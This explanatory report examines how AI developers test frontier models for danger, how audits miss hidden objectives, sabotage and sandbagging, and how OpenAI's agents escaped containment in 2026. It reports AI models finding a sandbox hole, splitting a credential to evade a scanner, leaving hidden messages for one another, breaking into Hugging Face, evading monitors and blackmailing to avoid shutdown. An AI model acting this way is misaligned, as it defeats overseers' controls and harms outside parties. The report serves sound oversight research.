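# Whether AI developers would recognise a dangerous system, and how the public would learn of it

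## What a dangerous model is and who sees it first

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. Its staff often work with a new model for months before any customer can use it, and some models never go on sale. During that time, nearly all the evidence about the model's dangers is inside the company, in test results, monitoring records and employees' experience of using it. Outsiders depend mostly on what the company chooses to publish, especially the system card, a report on a model's tests and risks that usually comes out with the release. Unless the model does harm that a victim notices, a warning will most likely have to come from someone inside the company or one of the few outsiders given access.

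### Capability, propensity and setting

Whether a model is dangerous depends on what it can do, what it tends to do, and what surrounds it.

Capability is what a model can do. Developers test it with dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Propensity is what a model tends to do unasked. OpenAI's December 2026 post *How we measure alignment* gives examples from the company's tests of agents, which are models that act on a computer over many steps. Testers check whether an agent gets round an explicit denial, hides an obstacle that kept it from finishing a task, takes destructive actions, exceeds its permissions or carries out unauthorised requests from other agents. A highly capable model with none of these tendencies can still do great harm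 if a person asks it to.

A model's setting consists of its safeguards and access. Safeguards include training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), and monitors that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Access covers who can use the model and what the model can reach, such as the internet, the company's code, and perhaps the machines used to train its successor.

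*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, describes the "helpful-only" model, a version that complies with every request, including harmful ones. Developers keep such versions for research. Suppose a few researchers run one on an isolated machine to find out how much it knows about pathogens. It answers everything, but little can go wrong because only the people grading the answers see them. If the company builds the same model, unchanged, into an assistant for all its employees and contractors, any of them who wants help with a pathogen can get it.

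A verdict of "safe" applies to a model in a particular setting, and it no longer holds when somebody widens access or removes a safeguard. OpenAI concedes that nobody can put a model into every possible environment, so its researchers have to infer how it will behave from a limited number of them.

### From training to release

*Managing frontier AI risk*, an OpenAI post from November 2026, divides the life of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Internal testing appears separately below because it involves different people.

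| Stage | Who can see the model | What everyone else has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The research team | Company announcements, if there are any |
| Internal testing | Test teams and, by invitation, outside evaluators | Nothing until the company or the evaluators publish |
| Internal deployment | A few leaders, chosen teams or the whole staff | Results that the company decides to show |
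| Release | Customers | The system card and reports from users |

Usually, the fewest people see a model when it is least finished. OpenAI acknowledges in *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) that models in development may not have completed their safety training. Much therefore depends on isolation at this stage. OpenAI tightened that isolation after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents broke into another company's systems during a test. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the November post, frontier models now train without a live internet connection, and a central control can halt further output from research runs within 35 seconds of a stop order.

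Once staff start to use the model for their own work, they may give it wider internet access and let it use the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, which IT之家 notes increases the risk. Stix and colleagues distinguish between giving access to the whole company, to selected teams, and to a small group such as the leadership. Limiting access to fewer people lowers the chance that an employee misuses the model, but it also leaves fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

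Outside evaluators, such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute, are bodies independent of the developer that test models or review evidence. Their access has recently begun to extend to earlier stages of development. In November 2026 OpenAI named four of them, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the assessment, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved partway through training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with a remit covering everything from training to internal deployment.

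Assessors still see much less than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to staff, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

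The gap between first internal use and release can be long. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. A more recent case illustrates what can happen in the meantime. Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, so the public knew that the model existed and was good at mathematics. The public did not learn until 20 July, from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), that the company had built the model to work alone for very long periods and that, during limited internal use, it had behaved in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured.

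In one run, staff told the model to post its results on a public benchmark only to Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions asked for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox blocked the GitHub submission, and earlier models had given up at that point. This model spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and then submitted its result on GitHub. In another run, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them only at the moment of use, so the whole string was never scanned.

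OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows a whole run instead of single actions. It then restored limited internal use. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and staff judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. That is encouraging, though the set of replays was small and OpenAI assessed the results itself.

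Some models may never be released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, Mills (2026) writes that both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell, and that people inside the companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Keeping a model internal would also remove the stage at which customers can try it and developers normally publish a system card, so the public would know the model mainly by its results.

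### Thresholds in safety policies

In a safety policy, a developer sets thresholds of dangerous capability and commits to particular steps when a model crosses one. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated such a policy in 2025, and most risk management of this kind remains voluntary.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two risk thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, the company will not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model still under development reaches Critical, the company must also have safeguards in place during development, and only this stricter rule expressly covers models that will never be released. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's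 leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision, with no vote for outsiders at any step.

The framework has lagged behind the models. OpenAI stated in answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) that none of its models had reached the Critical level and that it expected to update the framework before any did. By August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), models were reaching Critical in cyber capability while the company was still rewriting its rules. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers legal requirements such as those of the EU AI Act. The two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so a model could in principle cross a threshold in one but not the other.

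OpenAI has since argued for an earlier checkpoint. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company says it is still building towards a full safety case of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

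All of this depends on someone noticing when a model crosses a danger threshold. Bengio and colleagues warn that this has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

### How the worry came into the open

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI after three years on its technical staff. On 17 September 2024 he told a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he saw "a real risk [OpenAI] will miss important dangerous capabilities in future AI systems" (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). He said OpenAI had pioneered parts of the testing but had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour. He also said that the team responsible for controlling systems that could outwit their supervisors no longer existed, because its leaders had struggled to get resources and left. For long periods, he added, he and hundreds of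 other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen GPT-4.

Saunders was in a position to know how the company worked, and his charges are serious, but they do not include a case in which OpenAI had missed a dangerous capability. The dangerous capability he described, the new o1 model's ability to help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat, was already known. He did not estimate how often a miss might happen. He attached to his testimony the "Right to Warn" letter, in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for the freedom to raise such concerns.

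Four months after Saunders spoke of tests that might fail, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* raised the problem that tests might also come too late. Testing before release suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger their buyers, but a powerful AI model can do harm before it is released. Thieves may copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Employees may misuse it in secret, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research. A company can end the last two risks if it stops using the model, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist. METR asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, to disclose what they find, and to protect whistleblowers much better. It acknowledged that testing before release is still necessary, and that secrecy about a model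 gives some protection against theft.

In April 2025 Stix and colleagues examined internal deployment. They argued that a company has less reason to spend money on making a model safe when only its own staff will use it, because its reputation with customers is less at stake. Safeguards also tend to reduce performance, so the company faces some pressure to loosen them. If internal testing is thin as well, staff may discover what a model can do only by using it, after they have built it into their work. The worst outcomes they consider are a model that covertly pursues its own goals while it helps to build its successor, and a company that gains enormous power without anyone outside noticing.

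They admitted that much of this was speculation, because companies had published so little about their internal practice. OpenAI's accounts of 2026 have since supported the more modest claims. Its staff do connect unreleased models to internal systems, and they have found failures in use that earlier tests had missed. We can't infer much about the worst outcomes from either fact.

### Failing to notice and failing to tell

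One of two reasons the public can remain unaware of a dangerous model is that its developer does not recognise the danger. A test may pass a dangerous model as safe, and the share of dangerous models it passes is its miss rate. Or a model may already have done something harmful that the company has not yet connected with its own system. The time between the event and that connection is the time to recognition.

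The public may also be unaware of a dangerous model because its developer knows of the danger but has not disclosed it. The time to disclosure runs from the event to the day the public learns of it. An insider is a current or former employee or contractor with non-public knowledge of a developer's systems. Insiders can shorten the time to disclosure by becoming whistleblowers, which means reporting the danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company.

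Tests missed the behaviour of OpenAI's long-running model, but monitoring during use picked it up. The public account followed at least several weeks later, since by 20 July the model had already been back in use for that long. OpenAI reports that other participants in the benchmark had meanwhile seen the GitHub submission and built record-setting entries on it. The company had not yet explained publicly that the submission was the product of a sandbox escape.

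Better tests don't help if a company knows its model is dangerous and keeps quiet, and legal protection for whistleblowers doesn't help if nobody inside has noticed the danger. An awkward case falls between these two, when a single employee or team is convinced of a danger but management is not. The company may then sincerely believe that it has nothing to disclose.

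## How developers test for danger and how tests miss it

Developers find out what a new model can do mainly by testing it. A dangerous-capability evaluation usually has five steps. Staff choose a threat, build tasks that represent it, get the model to perform as well as it can on those tasks, compare the results with a threshold, and decide what to do. An error in any of the first four steps can make a dangerous model look safe, and the people making the decision may have no way to notice the error.

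### From a threat to a decision

Developers begin by describing the harm they want to test for. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model GPT-6 Astra, defines the company's Critical threshold. A model reaches it if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Testers use descriptions like this to decide what to look for, so they don't test for threats that nobody has thought of.

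Testers can't let a model attack a real bank or hospital, so they build substitutes, such as practice networks with known flaws or questions about laboratory procedures. These tasks can be too narrow. Someone trying to grow a pathogen would need help through months of laboratory work, including when an experiment fails, and exam questions cover little of that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes consistent gaps between what AI agents appear able to do on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and what they do reliably in practice.

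*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that nobody can predict the size of the difference from results in one format alone. A developer that tests only with multiple-choice questions may therefore misjudge a model that will write open-ended answers or act on a computer.

A test also becomes saturated once models solve nearly every task in it. Its score then can't distinguish a model that has just reached that level from one far beyond it. The developer has to build harder tasks or rely more on judgement, and some system cards include surveys of staff who have worked with the model.

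Drawing out a model's best performance, known as elicitation, takes time and skill. Testers try different instructions, supply tools, allow repeated attempts and may use a helpful-only version so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. If they do too little of this, a low score reflects their lack of effort more than the model's lack of ability. Bengio and colleagues note that recent progress increasingly comes from techniques applied after initial training, including the use of extra computing power while a model works on an answer. Someone with a larger budget may therefore get better performance from the same model months later than the testers did.

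Tools added after the test cause a similar problem. A tester may question the bare model through its API, the interface other programs use to send it requests, while customers later use it as an agent with a browser and a code editor. *Safety Under Scaffolding* warns that testing through the API alone misrepresents how safe such an agent will be. In The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK AI Security Institute cautions that cheating in tests can also make models look more capable than they are.

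Developers then compare the test results with the threshold. A threshold is usually described in words, while most test results are numbers, so somebody has to decide how many solved tasks amount to an ability to attack "many well-protected systems". Two careful people could choose different numbers.

The final decision is fairly simple when a model clearly crosses the threshold. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached Critical and strengthened its protections before releasing it. Tests can also be inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards were a sensible precaution, but the tests had left the risk uncertain.

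When OpenAI staff pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, the model sometimes succeeded, so OpenAI could not rule out evasion by models of this class under such conditions. OpenAI's other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI released Astra and extended its monitoring to all outside use that involves tools.

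Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, or perform below their ability in tests. Their written reasoning has also become a less reliable guide to their behaviour, and OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor by reading its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol.

That decline was foreseeable. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following OpenAI's example and going further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning. OpenAI itself concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

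### What a pass is worth

How much a pass should reassure anyone depends on three numbers: how likely the model was to be dangerous before the test, how often the test misses dangerous models, and how often it flags safe ones by mistake. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before the test, and the test wrongly flags 5% of safe models. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 such models, 100 of them dangerous, at two different miss rates.

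| Out of 1,000 models | Miss rate of 40% | Miss rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 40 | 80 |
| Safe models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a model that passed is dangerous | 40 in 895, about 4.5% | 80 in 935, about 8.6% |
| Dangerous models that the test flags | 60 | 20 |
| Safe models that the test flags | 45 | 45 |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 60 in 105, about 57% | 20 in 65, about 31% |

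If a test misses 40% of dangerous models, a pass cuts the probability that a model is dangerous by a little more than half. If a second test misses 80%, a pass lowers the probability only from 10% to 8.6%, so the company learns little. Most models that the second test flags are safe, and a team that has dealt with several false alarms may start to take flags less seriously.

The calculation is an application of Bayes' theorem. If p is the probability of danger before the test, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

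P(dangerous, given a pass) = mp / [mp + (1 − f)(1 − p)].

How much a passed test should reassure someone depends heavily on how likely they thought danger was beforehand. An employee who has seen a model do something alarming might put the probability that it is dangerous at 50%, while a manager might put it at 10%. If the model passes the better of the two tests, the employee should lower that estimate to about 30% and the manager to 4.5%. They can therefore agree on how good the test is and still disagree about what to do.

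A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing. If it passes two independent tests, each with a 40% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, that chance falls to about 1.9%. But if both tests miss the same dangerous models, for instance because neither test provides a web browser, the second pass adds almost no evidence that the model is safe.

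Rare behaviour is even harder to rule out. Suppose testers run a model 3,000 times and never see it behave in a particular harmful way. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean runs would be about 5% (0.999 to the power of 3,000). Statisticians therefore put the 95% upper bound on the rate at about one in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, this bound is three divided by the number of clean runs.

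A rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 1,000 events in a million runs. A million runs is not many for a popular model, since Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Testers would need about three million clean runs to bring the bound down to one in a million. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero.

All this assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed case. This is evidence against frequent sabotage in settings like those tested, but sabotage could still happen too rarely to show up in that number of runs.

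Developers can make tests resemble real use by replaying past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how a developer can take the opening of a conversation, with identifying details removed, let the new model write the next reply, and check the result. Testers therefore don't have to think of every possible failure in advance. This is hardest when the model uses tools, because testers may have to rebuild the files, websites or databases as they stood at the time.

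OpenAI ran a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A sample of that size is good for comparing two models on behaviours that both show occasionally. But by the rule of three, a behaviour that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still occur as often as once in 18,000.

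### Auditing models with planted faults

The 40% and 80% in the table are assumptions. To measure a real miss rate, researchers would have to know already which models are dangerous, which is what the test is meant to determine. They can avoid this problem by planting a fault in a model and asking other people to find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model at Anthropic to pursue an objective and keep it secret, then gave it to teams of researchers who did not know what the objective was (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, March 2025). A team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team limited to the API did not, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026).

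This matters for outside evaluators, who often have little more than an API. But the evidence comes from a contest between a few teams, and Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* acknowledges that such evidence is weak. Auditors differ in skill, nobody can play the same game twice without knowing the answer, and it is nearly impossible to find enough experts for a statistically meaningful result. A more skilled team might have succeeded through the API.

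In 2025 Anthropic used AI agents as auditors, because researchers can start an agent afresh as often as they like. A single agent with tools found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and it tended to fix on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Searching the training data and using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, were key to success. A different agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found seven out of ten planted behaviours, but a person then had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Anthropic had also used the Marks game while developing its agent, so the score on that game may overstate the agent's ability.

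Later work has made the value of access less clear. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess when asked. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With its best tool, which generated a wide range of unfinished texts for the model to continue, it reached 58.0%. That tool did not require access to the model's internals, and the tools that used them performed worse overall.

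In the best *AuditBench* result, the investigator failed to find the right answer in 42% of attempts, close to the miss rate in the first column of the table. The comparison is rough, because an auditor can suspect a model without identifying what is wrong with it. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one would probably have done better. But it could submit ten guesses and needed only one to be correct.

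Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs when they planted the behaviour through documents describing it. Its advantage largely disappeared when they used examples of the behaviour and then applied the stronger training against confession. A developer auditing a new model can't know in advance which of these cases is closer to its own, or whether an unplanned fault would resemble either.

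Anthropic obtained its most encouraging result on models that made no effort to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of five versions of an internal Claude model, three of them trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. Samuel Bowman then had two hours to work out which of the five models were saboteurs, the same job he does in Anthropic's real audits. He got all five right and put the chance that each saboteur was working against the company above 97%.

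The agent alone caught only one of the three. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always recorded the sabotage, but the evidence disappeared when it summarised thousands of conversations and averaged their scores. Bowman found the other two by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself. So an alarming result may be in the company's files but not in the summary its managers read.

Models that hide their abilities are harder to test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a project that involved the UK AI Security Institute, auditors could not reliably pick out models that were underperforming on purpose.

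Developers also increasingly use models to carry out safety research, so a misaligned model might one day corrupt the tests. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a human expert played the part of such a model. The expert ran ten safety experiments honestly and produced twelve sabotaged versions. Twenty-five auditors, given the full record of the work, help from AI and 90 minutes for each case, tried to identify the sabotaged ones.

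Over 104 audits, the human auditors did barely better than guessing. In randomly chosen pairs of audits, one of a sabotaged experiment and one of an honest experiment, the sabotaged experiment was rated more suspicious 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The auditors fully identified a planted flaw in 17% of their chances to do so. The best AI auditors probably did better than people, but they also missed most of the flaws. Since no model is known to have sabotaged an experiment unprompted, the study measures how well auditors would cope with an expert saboteur and doesn't estimate how likely one is.

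False alarms would also be a problem. About half of the cases in the experiment were sabotaged, but in practice the share might be tiny. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of research projects were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the projects such auditors flagged would actually have been sabotaged.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Developers combine tests, audits and monitoring into an argument that a model is safe enough to use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), for instance, concludes that there is a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models will act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Part of the evidence is that audits before deployment found no signs of sabotage. The conclusion therefore depends on how reliable the audits are, which is why Treutlein and colleagues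 set out to test them.

A low estimate of this kind has a general weakness, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, analysed with particle accelerators in mind. Suppose that a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a million. Strictly, that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. To get the probability that matters, we have to add the chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens anyway. With X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound", the formula is

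P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the report is flawed and, if it is, a 1% risk of disaster. The total risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

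A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Errors can lie in the underlying theory, in the model of the particular problem or in the calculation. For an AI company, a theory might be a general view of how training shapes behaviour, and a model might be the assumption that its tests cover the ways a system could cause harm. Auditors have often missed planted faults, so an argument that relies on one audit could easily have more than a 1% chance of being wrong.

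In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb asked whether the heat of an explosion could start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others correctly calculated that it could not, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. But only a small circle working in secret could check the argument beforehand, and the public had no part in accepting whatever risk remained. The physicist Arthur Compton described the question in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*.

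The United States exploded the Castle Bravo device on 1 March 1954. Its designers were leading experts who knew that the stakes were high, but they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and the actual yield was 15. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model, since the designers understood the theory but had left out the contribution of lithium-7, an ingredient that turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

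A flaw in a safety argument does not always mean that the danger was greater than the argument claimed. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists had put the risk that it would create a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion per year. Five years after it began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the reasoning. The Earth's survival was weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected calculation gave a lower risk, below one in a trillion per year.

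The formula's result depends heavily on what the risk would be if the argument failed, which hardly anyone can say. In the example above, if a flaw carried a risk of only one in a million, the total would stay at one in a million. Critics can also say that a flaw might make the true risk lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, there is almost no room below it, so errors mostly push the figure up. They apply the same doubt to their own paper. In one of their examples, a stated risk of one in a billion would rise to about one in ten million even if there were a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value.

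No argument can remove the possibility of error, but a second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions can reduce it. Physicists did this for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have produced similar ones without destroying the Earth. If that argument also failed, the long lives of certain dense stars would still rule out black holes that could swallow the Earth quickly. An AI developer could likewise combine capability tests, audits and a tightly sealed setting, provided the setting would still contain the system if the tests had missed something.

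Very confident statements deserve particular care. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below one in 10⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the collider. The chance of an error in the reasoning is bound to be far larger.

### What developers can see that others can't

Despite these weaknesses, nobody is better placed to find a dangerous model than the company that built it. The company has the weights, so it can examine the model's internals. It knows what was in the training data, where the agents in Anthropic's experiment found much of their evidence. It also has records of how people used earlier models, so it can replay real conversations that outsiders have never seen. And it can test for longer than anyone else, returning to the model after each surprising result. But logs and monitors help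 only if somebody acts on them, and OpenAI's staff missed alerts in 2026.

Developers have also repeatedly published findings that reflect badly on their own products. Anthropic reported in 2025 that, in some experimental scenarios, models from several companies, including Anthropic, would resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later described four more failures in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. OpenAI reported in its launch document that Astra had become harder to monitor. Anthropic released its sabotage report with two reviews, one by METR.

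These disclosures are good evidence that at least some developers look for bad news and sometimes share it, since a company that wanted only to reassure people would have published none of them. They are weaker evidence that developers share all of it, because outsiders can't count the findings that companies didn't publish.

Competitors can provide some check on each other's models. Anthropic has tested OpenAI's models for harmful tendencies in simulated settings. It found none of them egregiously misaligned, but saw some concerning behaviour in all of them. Testers from a competitor have the right expertise and no wish to flatter the product, but API access limits what they can find.

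More testing can only partly make up for limited access to a model. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit, varying how much the auditor could see of a model's internals, how many questions it could ask and how large an analysis it could run. For estimating whether a model treats two groups of people differently, more questions and more thorough analysis mattered more than access. For detecting whether a language model was lying, access mattered more, though the first level of access to the model's internals brought most of the benefit. When the auditor had not trained on the kind of lie being told, deeper access did not always help, but a larger analysis still did. An outside evaluator may therefore not need as much access as the developer has, but for detecting deception, more questions and analysis are a poor substitute for some access to the model's internals.

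## How long it took to notice the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. They did not connect the break-in with their own agents until 20 July, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face had announced it. Nearly all these dates come from OpenAI's own report, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August.

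The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI runs the test without the safeguards it uses in its products and relies on a sealed environment to contain the agents. Most of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never intended to release.

### Signs before the attack

By mid-May, agents in ordinary training runs had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal service they shared. On 26 May some of them reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using this improvised message board. OpenAI's account omits which team this was, how its members interpreted the behaviour and whom they told. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still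 did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

The lost weeks may also have affected the training of OpenAI's persistent model. That training began on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which bases its timeline on a talk by the company. The model had access to the same service, which still held the earlier agents' messages. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on. If someone had closed the message board in May, the model might not have learned this behaviour.

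On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many entry points on a network, as intruders often do. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the shared service to leave messages for one another and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

The news had therefore reached people whose advice decided whether the run continued, and they had most of the facts. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but they probably expected signs of hacking because ExploitGym is a hacking test. Suppose that one such test in 100 gets out of control, and that all of those set off an alert, as do half of the well-contained tests. An alert then raises the probability of a loss of control only from 1% to about 2%, and it would be sensible not to stop every test that caused one. But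 the responders had also found agents from supposedly separate runs talking to each other, which was much stronger evidence because it should not happen at all in a well-contained test.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and it stopped working. An alert followed the next day. This time the responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other changes, and concluded that someone or something had taken control of the service. They took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. On 6 July they reported the underlying flaw to the company that makes the software. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

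This response was quick and, as computer security, fairly thorough. The responders seem to have treated the event as a product flaw that they had now repaired. On that view it made sense to restart the tests, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. The responders did not treat the event as evidence about the models, which had searched for a flaw and might search for another.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. It says this was partly because the behaviour was new, did not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents, and needed specialists from several teams to interpret. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, accuses the company of having "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped,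 a claim no court has tested. Ignoring signs and missing them are different faults, and it is unclear from the events which description fits better. On 27 June staff saw the behaviour and decided to let it continue, though perhaps without knowing that agents had gained administrator access the day before. On 5 July they acted but misjudged what they were dealing with.

### How OpenAI found out

The agents obtained their first confidential data from Hugging Face's working systems early on 11 July, and the attack lasted until 13 July. OpenAI reports no alert from its monitoring between 5 and 19 July. Hugging Face noticed the intruders itself and announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, but it did not know whose they were.

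OpenAI got in touch the next day. It did so as a Hugging Face customer, to ask whether the attack had affected any of its data. (Willison dates this contact to 16 July.)

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to the shared service. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began to stop the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. They had no reason yet to link it with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

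Recognition came nine days after the attack began and seven days after it ended. The public waited five days to learn of the attack and ten to learn who was responsible.

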